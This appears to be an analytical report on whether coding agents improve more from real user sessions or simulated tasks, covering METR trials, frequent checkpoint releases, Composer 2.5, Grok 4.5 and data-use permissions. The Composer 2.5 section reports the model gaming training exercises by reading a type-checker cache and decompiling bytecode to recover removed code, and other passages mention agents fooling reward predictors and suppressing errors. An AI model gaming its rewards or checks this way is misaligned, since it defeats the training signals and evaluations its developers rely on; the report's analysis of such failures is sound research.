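### How well developers judge the help they get

Developers can misjudge an assistant even when they know the software well. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use it, though the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent.

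This result is now mostly out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. In a follow-up trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent among ten returning developers and by 4 per cent among 47 new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because 30 to 50 per cent of developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

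The gap between what developers believe and what is measured matters for training, but less than it first appears. If developers overrate every output by the same amount, the error cancels out of the average update, as differences in task difficulty do. Training suffers when they overrate some kinds of output more than others, such as confident explanations or long, tidy-looking code. METR's trial did not measure whether developers do this. It measured how long tasks took, and Becker and colleagues found little difference in the quality of the work that developers submitted with and without AI.

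Users can accurately judge an output to be good even when the task was not worth doing. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. One explanation is that people take on less valuable work because AI lets them do it quickly. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but matters little to the project. The researcher may still be delighted with it, and training on that reaction makes the model better at building dashboards.

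The survey's figures may be too high, since METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used records of seven employees' work with Claude Code instead of self-reports, and estimated that the tool sped up their tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13. But it treats these figures as an upper limit on the real benefit, partly because people do different tasks when they have an agent.

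### Testing a model that changes several times a day

A regression suite is a set of tests that engineers rerun after every change to check that nothing has got worse. It can only detect a decline in what it measures. A suite that counts solved programming tasks would miss an agent that solves them just as often but has begun to suppress errors like the one in the online shop.

Releasing a new checkpoint about every five hours makes small declines easy to miss. If a suite has 500 tasks and the model solves 60 per cent of them, chance gives the score a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If each checkpoint were 0.2 points worse than the last, no single comparison would reveal the decline, but after 30 releases, or about six days, the model would be 6 points worse. Engineers can guard against this by comparing every checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as with its predecessor.

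Live monitoring also takes time. After OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update, it needed about two days to conclude that the model was misbehaving. In two days, Cursor could release nine or ten checkpoints, each trained partly on users' reactions to the one before. Engineers who then found a fault would have to work out when it began and how far to roll back the model.

Frequent releases do have advantages. Each update is small, so a change in behaviour is easier to trace to its cause than it was for OpenAI, which had combined several changes in one release. A company that releases quickly can also replace a bad checkpoint within hours. The fall in Composer's editing rate showed up as a trend across checkpoints, and a company with two releases a year would not have that kind of evidence.

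People can't thoroughly examine a new model every five hours. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good, and in some cases to test models with volunteers before release. A company could apply such checks to one checkpoint a week and use automated tests for the rest. It would also need to read samples of real sessions, because Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour may appear only in situations like those in training, and the company that trained the model is the one with those records.

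### Slower signals

Later events in a program's life are better evidence of its quality than the developer's first reaction. The table lists the main ones and their approximate delays.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared build and automated tests | Minutes to hours | Whether the change works with the rest of the project | Checks only what someone thought to test |
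| Code review | Hours to days | Another programmer's view of correctness and style | Reviewers disagree and overlook things |
| Reverts (undoing a change) | Days to weeks | Someone had a reason to remove it | Plans change, and good code goes too |
| Survival after review | Weeks to months | The code withstood later work on the project | Neglected code also survives |
| Incidents and security reports | Weeks to years | Actual harm to users | Rare and hard to trace to one edit |

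Review is the best studied of these. Reed's figure for bug fixes that pass automated tests but would not satisfy maintainers comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide what goes into open-source projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. Some of the changes they rejected had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not fix the bug.

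The same study also measured how noisy review is by having the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. They approved only 68 per cent. METR's estimate that half of the AI changes fall short allows for this inconsistency. The agents, the newest of which dated from late 2025, also could not revise their work after criticism, whereas human contributors normally can. That criticism could be more useful for training than the verdict, because it identifies what to change. A company that trained on verdicts alone would need many of them to average out the disagreement.

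Incidents are closest to what customers care about, but they provide the least data. Suppose one edit in 1,000 causes an incident, and a new version of the agent halves that rate. A company would need about 47,000 edits from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. A company with a popular assistant could collect that many quickly, but it would then have to wait weeks or months for the incidents. It would also need its customers' operating records and a way to determine which of many edits caused each failure.

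The delay conflicts with the need for on-policy data. After 30 days at Cursor's fastest pace, the model would be more than 140 checkpoints past the version that wrote the code. A company could train a separate model to predict late outcomes from early evidence, such as the edit and the developer's reply, and use its predictions as the reward. Zhu and colleagues similarly predicted whether users would return days later, but these predictions alone barely distinguished one possible reply from another, so the researchers had to add signals from the next few messages to get a useful reward. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals are hard to predict from individual responses.

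A coding company would probably face the same difficulty, and its agent could also learn to write code that the predictor wrongly rates as safe. It would therefore make sense to keep some late outcomes out of training and use them only as a check. If edits with a high predicted reward had to be reverted as often as other edits, the engineers would know that the reward no longer measured quality. However, they would find this out weeks after replacing the model that made the edits.

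## Whether real use teaches what simulated environments cannot

Users' reactions can be worth training on, even if they are noisy and open to exploitation, as long as they contain information that constructed tasks lack. Unlike the laboratory view, the joined-loop view depends on this information.

### What real sessions contain

Real requests are more varied and less complete than the descriptions in most simulated tasks. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents and used language models to classify them. The most common specific request was to explain existing code (18.2 per cent of prompts). Debugging and writing new code each accounted for 12.1 per cent. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who has a fixed goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. Other users were vague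 and left decisions to the agent, or changed their minds partway through. Users objected to the agent's work or interrupted it in about half of all turns.

These developers had chosen to publish their sessions, and about 69 per cent of the data came from Claude Code, so customers of other assistants may behave differently. But an agent that has only seen complete descriptions has had no practice with requests like these. That lack of practice would also matter in research, where someone might ask why the loss jumped overnight without saying which run to look at, what the agent may change, or what would count as an explanation.

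Trainers can have a language model play the user. Jackson and colleagues find the person much harder to simulate than the computer, and argue that simulating the person always introduces error. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes this error in customer-service conversations, where simulated customers were politer and wordier than real ones and gave the agent more specific information. Only 1.0 per cent of the turns GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's turns. Agents therefore look more capable with simulated customers than they would be with real ones.

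*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters for training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small chatbot, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person. The other was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 people to compare the results. The chatbot trained with the role-playing model won 51 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained original, which is no detectable improvement. The chatbot trained with the fine-tuned model won 58 per cent.

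Using a larger model to role-play users didn't help. Using a larger model fine-tuned on real conversations raised the trained chatbot's win rate over the original on an automated benchmark from 68 to 75 per cent. Records of real conversations therefore contained information about users that a language model did not supply when told to act like a user.

On coding and debugging questions, that advantage of one trained chatbot over the other was not statistically significant, and practice with the fine-tuned user did not significantly improve the correctness of the code. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on questions with a right answer depends mainly on problem-solving and less on how the assistant handles the user. Their chatbots had only three billion parameters and held conversations of at most five exchanges, so the result may not hold for agents that work through long sessions with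 frequent objections. Still, it suggests that real use mainly helps a model work out what people want, and does less to improve its ability to solve an already specified problem.

### What simulation does better

A model can fail many times in a simulated environment without harming customers, which is most useful for practising actions that nobody can undo. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes training agents to operate websites, using synthetic copies for tasks that require a login, change stored data or include an irreversible step. The developers record people using a type of website. A coding agent then builds a working copy from the recordings and fills its database with an invented person's data. One of the six copies is a tool for managing machine learning experiments. In a similar copy, a research agent could practise deleting old checkpoints or restarting a cluster thousands of times, which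 no laboratory would permit on its real machines.

Trainers can also reward qualities that users overlook. When the agent wrote nearly all the code in a SWE-chat session, users kept 65 per cent of its lines, compared with 56 per cent when people and agents both contributed. But per line kept, that code introduced about 3.8 times as many security problems as code that people wrote themselves. Baumann and colleagues measured this by running an automatic scanner on the project before and after each change. They note that users may have kept more lines because they checked less carefully. Training on what these users kept would reinforce the insecure code. In a simulated environment, trainers can run the scanner on every attempt and penalise any security problems it finds. A company could also use the scanner to set rewards in live sessions, so the advantage comes from automatic checks rather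 than simulation.

Practice on synthetic tasks carries over to real software. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) reports that practice at building features in synthetic projects improved an agent on three of four measures. An agent trained on a mixture of feature building, bug fixing and other tasks did considerably better on SWE-bench Verified, whose bugs come from real projects, than one trained on bug fixing alone. The variety of tasks seems to matter as well as their number, and *Fara-1.5* reaches the same conclusion about environments.

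A company can use real sessions to decide what to simulate. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates computers. Its developers sorted records of real use into groups of skills. For each skill, a coding agent built an environment and tasks, and revised them until the tasks were solvable. Finding out what people ask for probably takes far fewer sessions than learning from their reactions, so this method weakens the advantage of having the most users. But scoring is still a problem. The same language model judges success in training and in the final tests, so any flaw in its judgement would affect both.

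### Composer 2.5

Cursor has plenty of real users, but the new methods it describes for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, do not use their reactions. Cursor trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2. During training, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected or created harder ones as training went on.

A model learns little from easy problems when training compares several attempts at the same task. If the model has a 95 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that 16 independent attempts all succeed is 0.95¹⁶, or 44 per cent. If the reward depends only on success, each of those attempts then earns exactly the group's average reward, and the update is zero. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the 16 attempts almost always include both successes and failures. Engineers can keep simulated tasks near that level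 as the model improves, but in live training users decide how hard the requests are.

One way to make a task is to have an agent delete one testable feature from a project with many tests while keeping the rest working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests provide the reward.

As Composer improved, it found ways around such exercises. In one case it found a cache left by a Python type checker, a program that looks for mismatched data types, and worked out the file format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, turning the compiled program into readable code, to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor discovered both workarounds with the help of monitoring agents.

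Searching the project for a leftover copy of the missing function worked only because the function had once existed. When a developer asks for a new feature, there is no such copy to find, so a model that learns this trick has learned nothing useful. Decompiling a library is harder for a scorer to classify, because it can be legitimate when the documentation is poor. Adding many more tasks creates more loopholes like these, and a stronger model can use ones that a weaker model missed. Engineers can at least fix the environment and run it again before any customer uses the model.

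Cursor also introduced a method for correcting individual mistakes with hints. It addresses the credit assignment problem. For an agent that calls an unavailable tool, it works like this:

1. Partway through a task, the model calls the missing tool and receives the error "Tool not found".
2. The training system inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
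3. The model calculates its probabilities for that message again, this time with the hint in view. These probabilities serve as the teacher.
4. The same model without the hint serves as the student. An update moves the student's probabilities for that message towards the teacher's.
5. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues to use the final reward for the whole session.

Cursor measures the gap between teacher and student with a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One common form is

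D = Σᵥ π(v | c) · log [ π(v | c) / π(v | c, h) ]

where c is the session so far, h is the hint, v is a possible next token and π is the probability the model gives it. Suppose each tool name is a single token. Without the hint, the model gives the missing tool a probability of 60 per cent, a text search 30 and a file reader 10. With the hint, these become 2, 78 and 20 per cent, and D is about 1.68. If training moves the unhinted probabilities to 10, 70 and 20 per cent, D drops to about 0.09. The model now usually picks a tool that exists, without needing the reminder.

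The teacher is the same model given a hint, so the method can only teach behaviour that the model is capable of when it has that hint. The training system also has to recognise the mistake and supply a suitable hint, which is simple when a tool is missing but harder when an explanation is confusing or a research decision is unwise. Cursor also applied hints to coding style and communication, but it has not described how it chose which messages to correct.

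A user's complaint can help identify which part of an answer was wrong, as in the method that recalculates token probabilities with the user's reply included. Composer 2.5 shows that trainers can use hints to make similarly precise corrections without a user, which weakens one argument for real use. But the trainers still have to know what a user would have wanted.

We can't tell from comparing Composer 2.5 with Composer 2 how much any of this helped, because Cursor changed the amount of training, the tasks and the methods together. Both models start from Kimi K2.5, so a better base model doesn't explain the difference between them.

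### Grok 4.5 and the Cursor logs

By contrast, SpaceXAI and Cursor trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, on real sessions. According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" that record developers working with agents. The aim was to teach the model how agents work inside a project as well as what finished software looks like. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) describes this as supplemental training on anonymised records of Cursor workflows.

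This was bulk training on logs, not online reinforcement learning. Developers could not have produced trillions of tokens with Grok 4.5 before its release, so most of the sessions must have come from other models. Elon Musk also wrote, in a post copied on Backlist, that a new Grok base model, apparently the one behind Grok 4.5, had already received "a lot of Cursor data" when reinforcement learning was still a few days away.

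The companies have not published the training objective for this stage. The usual choice would be to predict the next token, perhaps after removing poor sessions. Such training can teach a model what developers ask for, what error messages look like and how agents recover from mistakes, but it can also teach the model to make those mistakes. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* found direct imitation of sessions from production tools unstable for this reason. It used the execution logs to identify failed tool calls and excluded them from the update, but left them in the text so that the model could still learn from the recovery.

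Grok 4.5 did well on several coding tests. It solved 29 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, which can take hours and millions of tokens, more than any other model in SpaceXAI's comparison. On DeepSWE v1.1, a test of repairs to existing software, it scored 53 per cent, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 59 and Claude Fable 5 at 70. Outside companies ran some of the tests, including DeepSWE, so those scores are more trustworthy measures of the finished model, but they don't show what produced its abilities.

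Training the same model again without the Cursor data and comparing the results would show how much that data contributed. Neither Cursor's announcement nor SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) includes such a test, known as an ablation, and the scores in the model card are for the final version unless otherwise stated. SpaceXAI also changed much else at the same time. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* quotes the company on its use of tens of thousands of new Nvidia chips and on better filtering and selection of data. Cursor also mentions science problems, research papers and reinforcement learning on difficult tasks.

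Later versions come closer to a test but still don't provide one. According to the training summary, SpaceXAI made Grok 4.6, released in August, by training Grok 4.5 on additional data that included Cursor workflows. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a successor with a larger base model. The table gives each version's score on DeepSWE v1.1.

| Model | Score | Main disclosed changes |
|---|---|---|
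| Grok 4.5 | 53.0% | Trillions of tokens of Cursor data, among many other changes |
| Grok 4.6 | 65.2% | Further training of Grok 4.5 on data that included Cursor workflows |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.0% | Larger base model, longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks |

The comparison between 4.5 and 4.6 is the most suggestive, since both share a starting point and 4.6 scored 12 points higher. But only some of the added data came from Cursor, and nobody has reported what the same amount of further training would have achieved without Cursor's data. The testing software may also have differed, since the scores come from separate publications.

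Even in a proper ablation, researchers have to specify what, if anything, replaces the removed data. Suppose Grok 4.5 would have scored 45 per cent without the Cursor data, and 52 per cent with that data replaced by an equal amount of simulated sessions. The Cursor data would then be worth eight points by the first comparison and one by the second. The joined-loop view is right only if the gain in the second comparison is large.

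### Better data and measured progress

The source of coding data matters more if better data drives AI progress in general. Anson Ho makes that case in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Researchers measure software progress by how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Ho's best guess is that the requirement falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 50.

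If training became 10 times as efficient every year, it would be a million times as efficient after six years, roughly the time between GPT-2, released in 2019, and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the differences between the two models' designs could account for so large a gain, and he thinks better data explains a large part of it. He draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argues that most recent inventions had little effect compared with better data, and that even the exceptions, such as reinforcement learning on checkable answers, depend heavily on the datasets. AI companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments.

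Ho is not sure that better data is enough to explain the estimated rate of progress. Training on the outputs of other models is one of the most powerful ways to improve data, but some studies that tried to exclude models trained this way still found very fast progress. Another explanation is that a few inventions improve efficiency more as training runs grow. In one experiment, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. The estimates also largely miss improvements from reinforcement learning, because companies publish little about how much computing power they use for it.

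*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested the claim. The researchers trained small models on combinations of yearly training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent. But better data may matter less for large models, which have room for more low-quality text. The experiment covered only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and did not include synthetic data or records of real use. Most of the better datasets were more careful selections from the same web pages.

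These findings support the view that data is important, but they do not favour real use over simulation. Ho raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments alone could produce a software intelligence explosion, which would fit the laboratory view, though he thinks an explosion of any kind is less likely than he did before. Supporting the joined-loop view would require evidence that users' sessions are a better source of data than those environments. The experiment on Patel's website is a useful model for such a test because it varied the data and kept the training method fixed.

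### An experiment that would settle it

A company with both simulated tasks and real sessions could train several copies of one base model, varying only the training data in the last stage. Each copy would get the same computing power for its updates and the same amount of tuning.

| Copy | Material in the last stage | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | Simulated tasks | The alternative to real use |
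| Stored sessions | Half simulated tasks, half logs | Whether logs add anything, compared with simulation only |
| Stored sessions without reactions | The same, with users' replies and later edits removed | Whether the reactions matter or only the agents' work |
| Live sessions | Half simulated tasks, half online reinforcement learning | Whether fresh feedback beats stored logs |

The engineers should account separately for the cost of producing the data. The company pays for the computing power used in simulated attempts, while customers pay for much of what live sessions use. Training on real sessions could therefore improve a model less per step and still be the cheaper way to improve it. The engineers should also train each copy more than once, since chance can shift the scores.

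To address the question about AI research, the company should test the copies on research-engineering tasks rather than ordinary bug fixes. The tasks could include finding out why a training run failed, speeding one up, or detecting test examples that have leaked into the training data. They should be newer than every session in the logs and come from projects that do not appear there. To test whether skill from ordinary programming transfers, the company would also need to exclude sessions in which people built AI models.

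SpaceXAI already has an internal test with suitable content, in which agents diagnose reward hacking, audit training data, debug training systems and create new evaluations. But the test has only 29 tasks, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Detecting an improvement from 50 to 55 per cent with 80 per cent reliability would take about 1,600 independent attempts by each copy. Having all copies attempt the same tasks would reduce that number, but repeated attempts at a small set of tasks would provide little evidence about other kinds of research.

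The company could report the result as a compute multiplier, the measure Ho uses. If the simulation-only copy caught up after 10 per cent more training, the multiplier from the logs would be 1.1, and a laboratory without outside users could easily make up the difference. If the copy had not caught up after ten times as much training, the model would be learning something from real use that simulation lacked. The result could differ between tasks, as real sessions might help more with vague requests than with well-specified ones.

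Outside researchers could run a small test on stored sessions by comparing fine-tuning on real sessions with fine-tuning on simulated sessions of equal length. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) brings together 20,574 public sessions from 1,639 projects, including part of the SWE-chat collection. Researchers could use this dataset, though it is far smaller than Cursor's trillions of tokens. Only a company with its own users could test live sessions. Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 did not include a copy of the model given the same amount of extra simulated training, which this comparison would need.

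## Who may train on coding sessions, and which sessions contain AI research

A company needs the right to use real coding sessions before it can train on them. Users, their employers, and the laboratories whose models wrote the code can all refuse. Refusals are more common in some kinds of programming than in others, and they probably exclude a large part of the AI research done outside the company.

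### What the terms allow

Cursor's *Terms of Service*, in a copy from 1 September 2026, rule out training on users' inputs or the models' outputs unless the user has explicitly agreed. A setting called Privacy Mode controls this. When it is off, the company may store code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, found the same wording in the version dated 3 September 2026.

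Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on sessions from Copilot's individual plans unless the user opts out. The data includes accepted and edited suggestions, the code around the cursor, file names and how the user navigates a project. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private repositories, but it says it may use code that Copilot processes while someone works in one.

Both companies treat business accounts differently from individual ones, as the table shows.

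| Assistant | Date of terms | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | September to November 2026 | Training only with Privacy Mode off | Privacy Mode on by default, at least for Enterprise customers |
| GitHub Copilot | 24 April 2026 | Training unless the user opts out | No training |

It is unclear whether Privacy Mode is on by default for Cursor's smaller business customers. Cursor's *Privacy and data*, in a copy from 23 November 2026, describes it in one answer as on by default for all teams and in another as on by default for Enterprise teams. Administrators on both the smaller-business and Enterprise plans can lock the setting for everyone.

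Defaults matter because many people never change them. If one user in ten changed the setting, the company could train on sessions from 90 per cent of users under an opt-out rule and 10 per cent under an opt-in rule.

With Privacy Mode on, Cursor's model suppliers agree not to store users' data, though they may keep a session that triggers an abuse detector. Some models aren't covered by these agreements, and an administrator has to approve them before they can be used. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store sessions for training, and its data page gives no time limit.

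When a Copilot user opts out, GitHub stops collecting their data for training from that moment, according to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). Users can also ask GitHub to delete their personal data, but deleting a record does not reverse the changes that training on it has already made to a model's weights.

Cursor's terms define "usage data" separately as technical logs and what the company learns about how people use the product, excluding their code and the models' suggestions. Cursor may use this data to improve its service, and the clause makes no exception for Privacy Mode. A count of accepted suggestions might qualify as usage data, but computing the policy gradient for reinforcement learning also requires each suggestion and the code around it, both of which the terms protect. On this reading, Cursor could compare the acceptance rates of two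 checkpoints among all its users but train only on data from those who had agreed.

### Which software drops out

Business accounts contain much of the world's large private software, so leaving them out changes what the model practises on. Suppose 60 per cent of sessions come from business accounts, and 80 per cent of those involve a large private codebase. Among individual accounts, only 10 per cent do. Such codebases then account for

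0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

or 52 per cent of all sessions. If the company can train only on individual accounts, the share in its training data is 10 per cent.

Engineers could correct the proportions by giving more weight to sessions from large codebases. In this example, each of those sessions would have to count almost ten times as much as one from a smaller codebase, so a few sessions would dominate each update, as with reweighted logs. Weighting also would not supply what individual accounts lack altogether. A freelancer's large project may have no internal libraries, no compulsory code review and no code that 50 people have edited over ten years.

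Employers' rules can also keep code out of the training data, even when a programmer would have been happy to share it. Washington State University approves Copilot for its code only through the university's business licences. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) allows staff to use a personal plan on that code only if they turn training off and get written approval first. The guidance page *Cursor*, from the UK's environment department (Defra), advises against using the tool for government work with Privacy Mode off.

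AI companies have at least as much reason to protect their code. A start-up that trains its own models would presumably choose a business account, so the exclusions probably remove a larger share of AI research than of programming in general. None of the companies has published figures that would confirm this.

### Learning from another laboratory's model

Coding companies also restrict what customers do with the output. On 19 June 2025, Cursor banned the use of its service to train competing models (Schneider, 2025, *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*). Under the current terms, customers receive whatever rights Cursor has in the suggestions, but they may not use the suggestions or the service to "develop or train" a competing model. A customer can therefore own a piece of code and still break the contract by training a competing model on it. Read literally, the ban also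 covers an engineer at a rival laboratory who uses Cursor to write the training program for a new coding model. If rivals obey it, some of the sessions most relevant to AI research never take place in Cursor.

When Cursor resells another laboratory's model, a single session may contain text from the user, the computer and that model, and different permissions apply to each.

| Part of the session | Where it comes from | Permission needed for training |
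|---|---|---|
| Requests, project files and later edits | The user | The user's |
| Test results and error messages | The user's project | The user's |
| Code and tool calls by Composer | Cursor's own model | The user's |
| Code and tool calls by another laboratory's model | The other laboratory's model | The user's, and whatever the laboratory's contract requires |

Disputes arise over the last row. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's output, and a laboratory that forbids it is trying to stop competitors from acquiring its model's abilities cheaply.

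A reseller could try to learn from such a session without imitating the other company's model. In ordinary predictive training, it could minimise

−Σᵢ mᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where the y's are the tokens of the session, P is the probability the model gives each one, and mᵢ is 0 for tokens written by the other laboratory's model and 1 for the rest. The rival's text would stay in view as context but drop out of the update, like the failed tool calls in KAT-Coder's training. The drawback is that it would mainly learn to predict users and error messages. That would help it play a user in simulated tasks but would not directly teach it to program. The reseller could train it on the user's finished code instead, as Tencent did, but the finished code may include lines that the rival's model wrote and the user kept.

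Whether any of this is lawful depends on the contract. A ban on training with a model's *output* might allow the masked version, but a ban as broad as Cursor's own, which covers using the *service* to develop a competitor, might forbid it and might even rule out using the sessions to decide which tasks to simulate. Large resellers usually have custom contracts, which the public cannot read.

Online reinforcement learning mostly avoids the problem of other laboratories having a claim to the training data. It needs on-policy data, so Cursor trains Composer on Composer's own actions. Bulk training on old logs, the method used for Grok 4.5, may include sessions with other laboratories' models. Users' permission was enough for logs from Composer sessions, but whether logs from sessions with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could be used depends on what Cursor had agreed with those companies.

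### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

These contracts became important when one of OpenAI's competitors bought Cursor. Cursor began working with SpaceXAI on model training in April 2026, and the two companies announced the acquisition in June. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the sale was complete and said it would gain access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. SpaceX paid $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*.

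The sale brought together a large collection of coding sessions and a laboratory with the computing power to train on them. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July, before the sale closed. Cursor's terms forbid other companies from training on sessions only when the user has not agreed to training, so users who had turned Privacy Mode off may have given enough permission. But the data page describes that permission as covering "our models", and a user who agreed to help Cursor improve Composer might not have expected their sessions to be used to train Grok.

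On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and to provide no new models in the meantime. It said it was not confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms. Benzinga (2026) reports that the testimony concerned distilling OpenAI's models to train Grok.

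OpenAI was worried about what Cursor's new owner might do, but it did not accuse Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. A supplier has few ways to check for misuse, because once a reseller has stored a session, the supplier can't see whether engineers later put it in a training set.

Ending the contract would not have fully separated the companies either. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys. Those requests would still have passed through Cursor's servers, where Cursor assembles the final prompt.

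The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without naming a new date. On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, including Astra, its most capable line, will stay in the product, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI also credited technical progress by both companies' teams, so the protections may include software as well as contract terms, but neither company has explained what they are.

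OpenAI has not said why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wants revenue before it goes public and that SpaceX wants OpenAI as a data-centre customer. If those guesses are right, commercial interest can outweigh a laboratory's worry about helping a competitor.

Keeping the companies' data apart may also become harder. ITmedia's *SpaceX傘下のAIコーディングツール「Cursor」が「Grok Build」に刷新* (2026) reports that SpaceX has merged Cursor's product and machine-learning teams with those of its AI division. It adds that Grok Build's command-line tool can resume a session started in Claude Code or Codex. Such a session may bring in text written by Anthropic's or OpenAI's models even if the developer never selects those models in Grok Build.

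The episode shows that a supplier can threaten to withdraw when its reseller becomes a rival. It is not evidence that contracts have slowed anyone's training, because Cursor's users never lost access and SpaceXAI kept releasing new versions of Grok. A real cutoff could have slowed Cursor indirectly, since developers who wanted OpenAI's models might have left, and Cursor would then have had fewer Composer sessions to train on.

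### Where AI research sessions take place

Most customers of coding assistants probably build ordinary programs such as websites and business software. Some, including students, academics and small companies, train models. But training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, depends on private code and very large clusters of chips, so nearly all coding sessions for that work must take place inside a few laboratories.

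A laboratory can train on its own researchers' sessions without a customer's permission. It normally owns the code they write, and it sets the rules for the tools they use at work, subject to employment and privacy law. It can also ask a researcher what went wrong in a session and record whether the experiment eventually succeeded, which it could rarely do with a customer.

Some companies have said publicly that they train on employees' sessions. GitHub already used sessions from Microsoft's employees, and in March 2026 it announced that it would start using sessions from its own. Tencent and the Qwen team at Alibaba have also trained on their own engineers' sessions. These cases show that companies can collect such data and that it improves coding models. None of the three companies has reported training specifically on sessions of AI research.

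It is plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic train on their own researchers' sessions, but this is not documented. OpenAI has sorted the work its researchers give to coding agents into categories, so it clearly keeps and studies some records of that work, but it could do this without training on them. It also has a reason to be careful about training on them, because a model trained on internal research might reveal unpublished methods to customers. A laboratory could avoid that risk by training a separate model for its own staff, and outsiders might never learn that it existed.

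A large laboratory could produce enough sessions for such a model. If 1,000 researchers each gave an agent 20 tasks a day and reacted to the results, they would produce 20,000 judged sessions a day. If each update needed 25,000 sessions, the laboratory could update the model every 1.25 working days, or about 200 times a year. This is much slower than Cursor's five-hour cycle but far faster than releasing a new model every few months. Longer research tasks would mean fewer sessions a day and less frequent updates.

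Customers could still add a similar number of sessions if the product were popular enough. If they ran ten million sessions a day and 1 per cent involved building AI models, they would produce 100,000 such sessions. If only a tenth of those came from accounts that allowed training, the company could use 10,000, half as many as the laboratory's own researchers supply. Those sessions would cover a wider range of projects, but many would involve adapting a small model or connecting an existing one to an app. A model trained on them might learn general skills, such as finding an error in a data pipeline, without learning how a training run fails on thousands of chips.

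If internal sessions matter most to the loop between use and research, broad deployment is less necessary, as the laboratory view holds. Outside customers would still pay for the computing power, but neither their permission nor stricter rules on customer data would much affect the pace of research. Laboratories with many researchers who use agents heavily would have the advantage, and a company with a popular editor but little research of its own would gain less from its users than the joined-loop view suggests.

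If sessions from outside the laboratories matter, outsiders can slow the loop. A change from opt-out to opt-in could remove most of the data from individual accounts, and business customers could withhold theirs indefinitely. A company that lost half its usable sessions would have to wait twice as long for each batch, or halve the batch and accept about 41 per cent more random error in every update. It could also pay business customers for permission to train on their sessions, or buy another company that already had permission.

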